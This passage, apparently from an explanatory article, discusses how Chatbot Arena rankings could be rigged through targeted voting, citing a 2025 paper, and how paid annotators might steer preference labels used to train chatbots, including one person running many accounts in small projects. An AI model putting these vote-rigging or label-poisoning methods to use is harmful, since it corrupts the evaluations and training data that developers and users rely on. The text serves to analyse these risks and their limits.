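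An attacker would have to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast the 700 votes, and 206,000 to cast the 3,100, because the chosen model appears in only a small share of comparisons. However, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a more efficient attack that also uses comparisons between other models, since every vote can affect the whole ranking. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's position.

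These figures show what an attacker could do if the site's defences failed, not what voters actually do. In the paper on adversarial manipulation, Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no real attempts, and they worked with the researchers to strengthen the site's defences. Someone has claimed online to have rigged votes to win bets on the rankings, but the operators said their defences would stop such an attack.

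### A paid annotator's stake and influence

Most paid annotators have less reason to steer the model than someone with a financial stake in a leaderboard, because their pay doesn't depend on how the model turns out. They would usually gain more for themselves by taking shortcuts to save time.

A single annotator also has little influence in a large project. If a system averages everyone's reports equally, an annotator who reports 1.0 instead of 0.6 moves the average by 0.4 divided by the number of annotators. The shift is 0.2 with two annotators, 0.01 with OpenAI's 40 contractors and about 0.00006 with NVIDIA's 6,400 annotators. NVIDIA's filtering of outliers would reduce the shift further. But at OpenAI, where most pairs had a single label, a dishonest choice would usually have remained in the data unless someone checked it.

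But low stakes and little individual influence may not prevent the kind of change seen in the ultimatum game, where participants rejected more unfair offers even when they had nothing to gain, and tended to change in the same direction. If all 6,400 annotators reported 1.0 instead of 0.6, the average would rise by 0.4, even though each annotator has little influence on it. As with any shared bias, collecting more labels from similar people would not correct the error, and neither would taking the median.

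Deliberate steering by individual annotators is a more realistic concern in small projects. If three people split the labeling equally for a rarely spoken language, each controls a third of the data, and each may care strongly about how a chatbot discusses their country's politics or religion. One person running many accounts could gain similar influence in a larger project.
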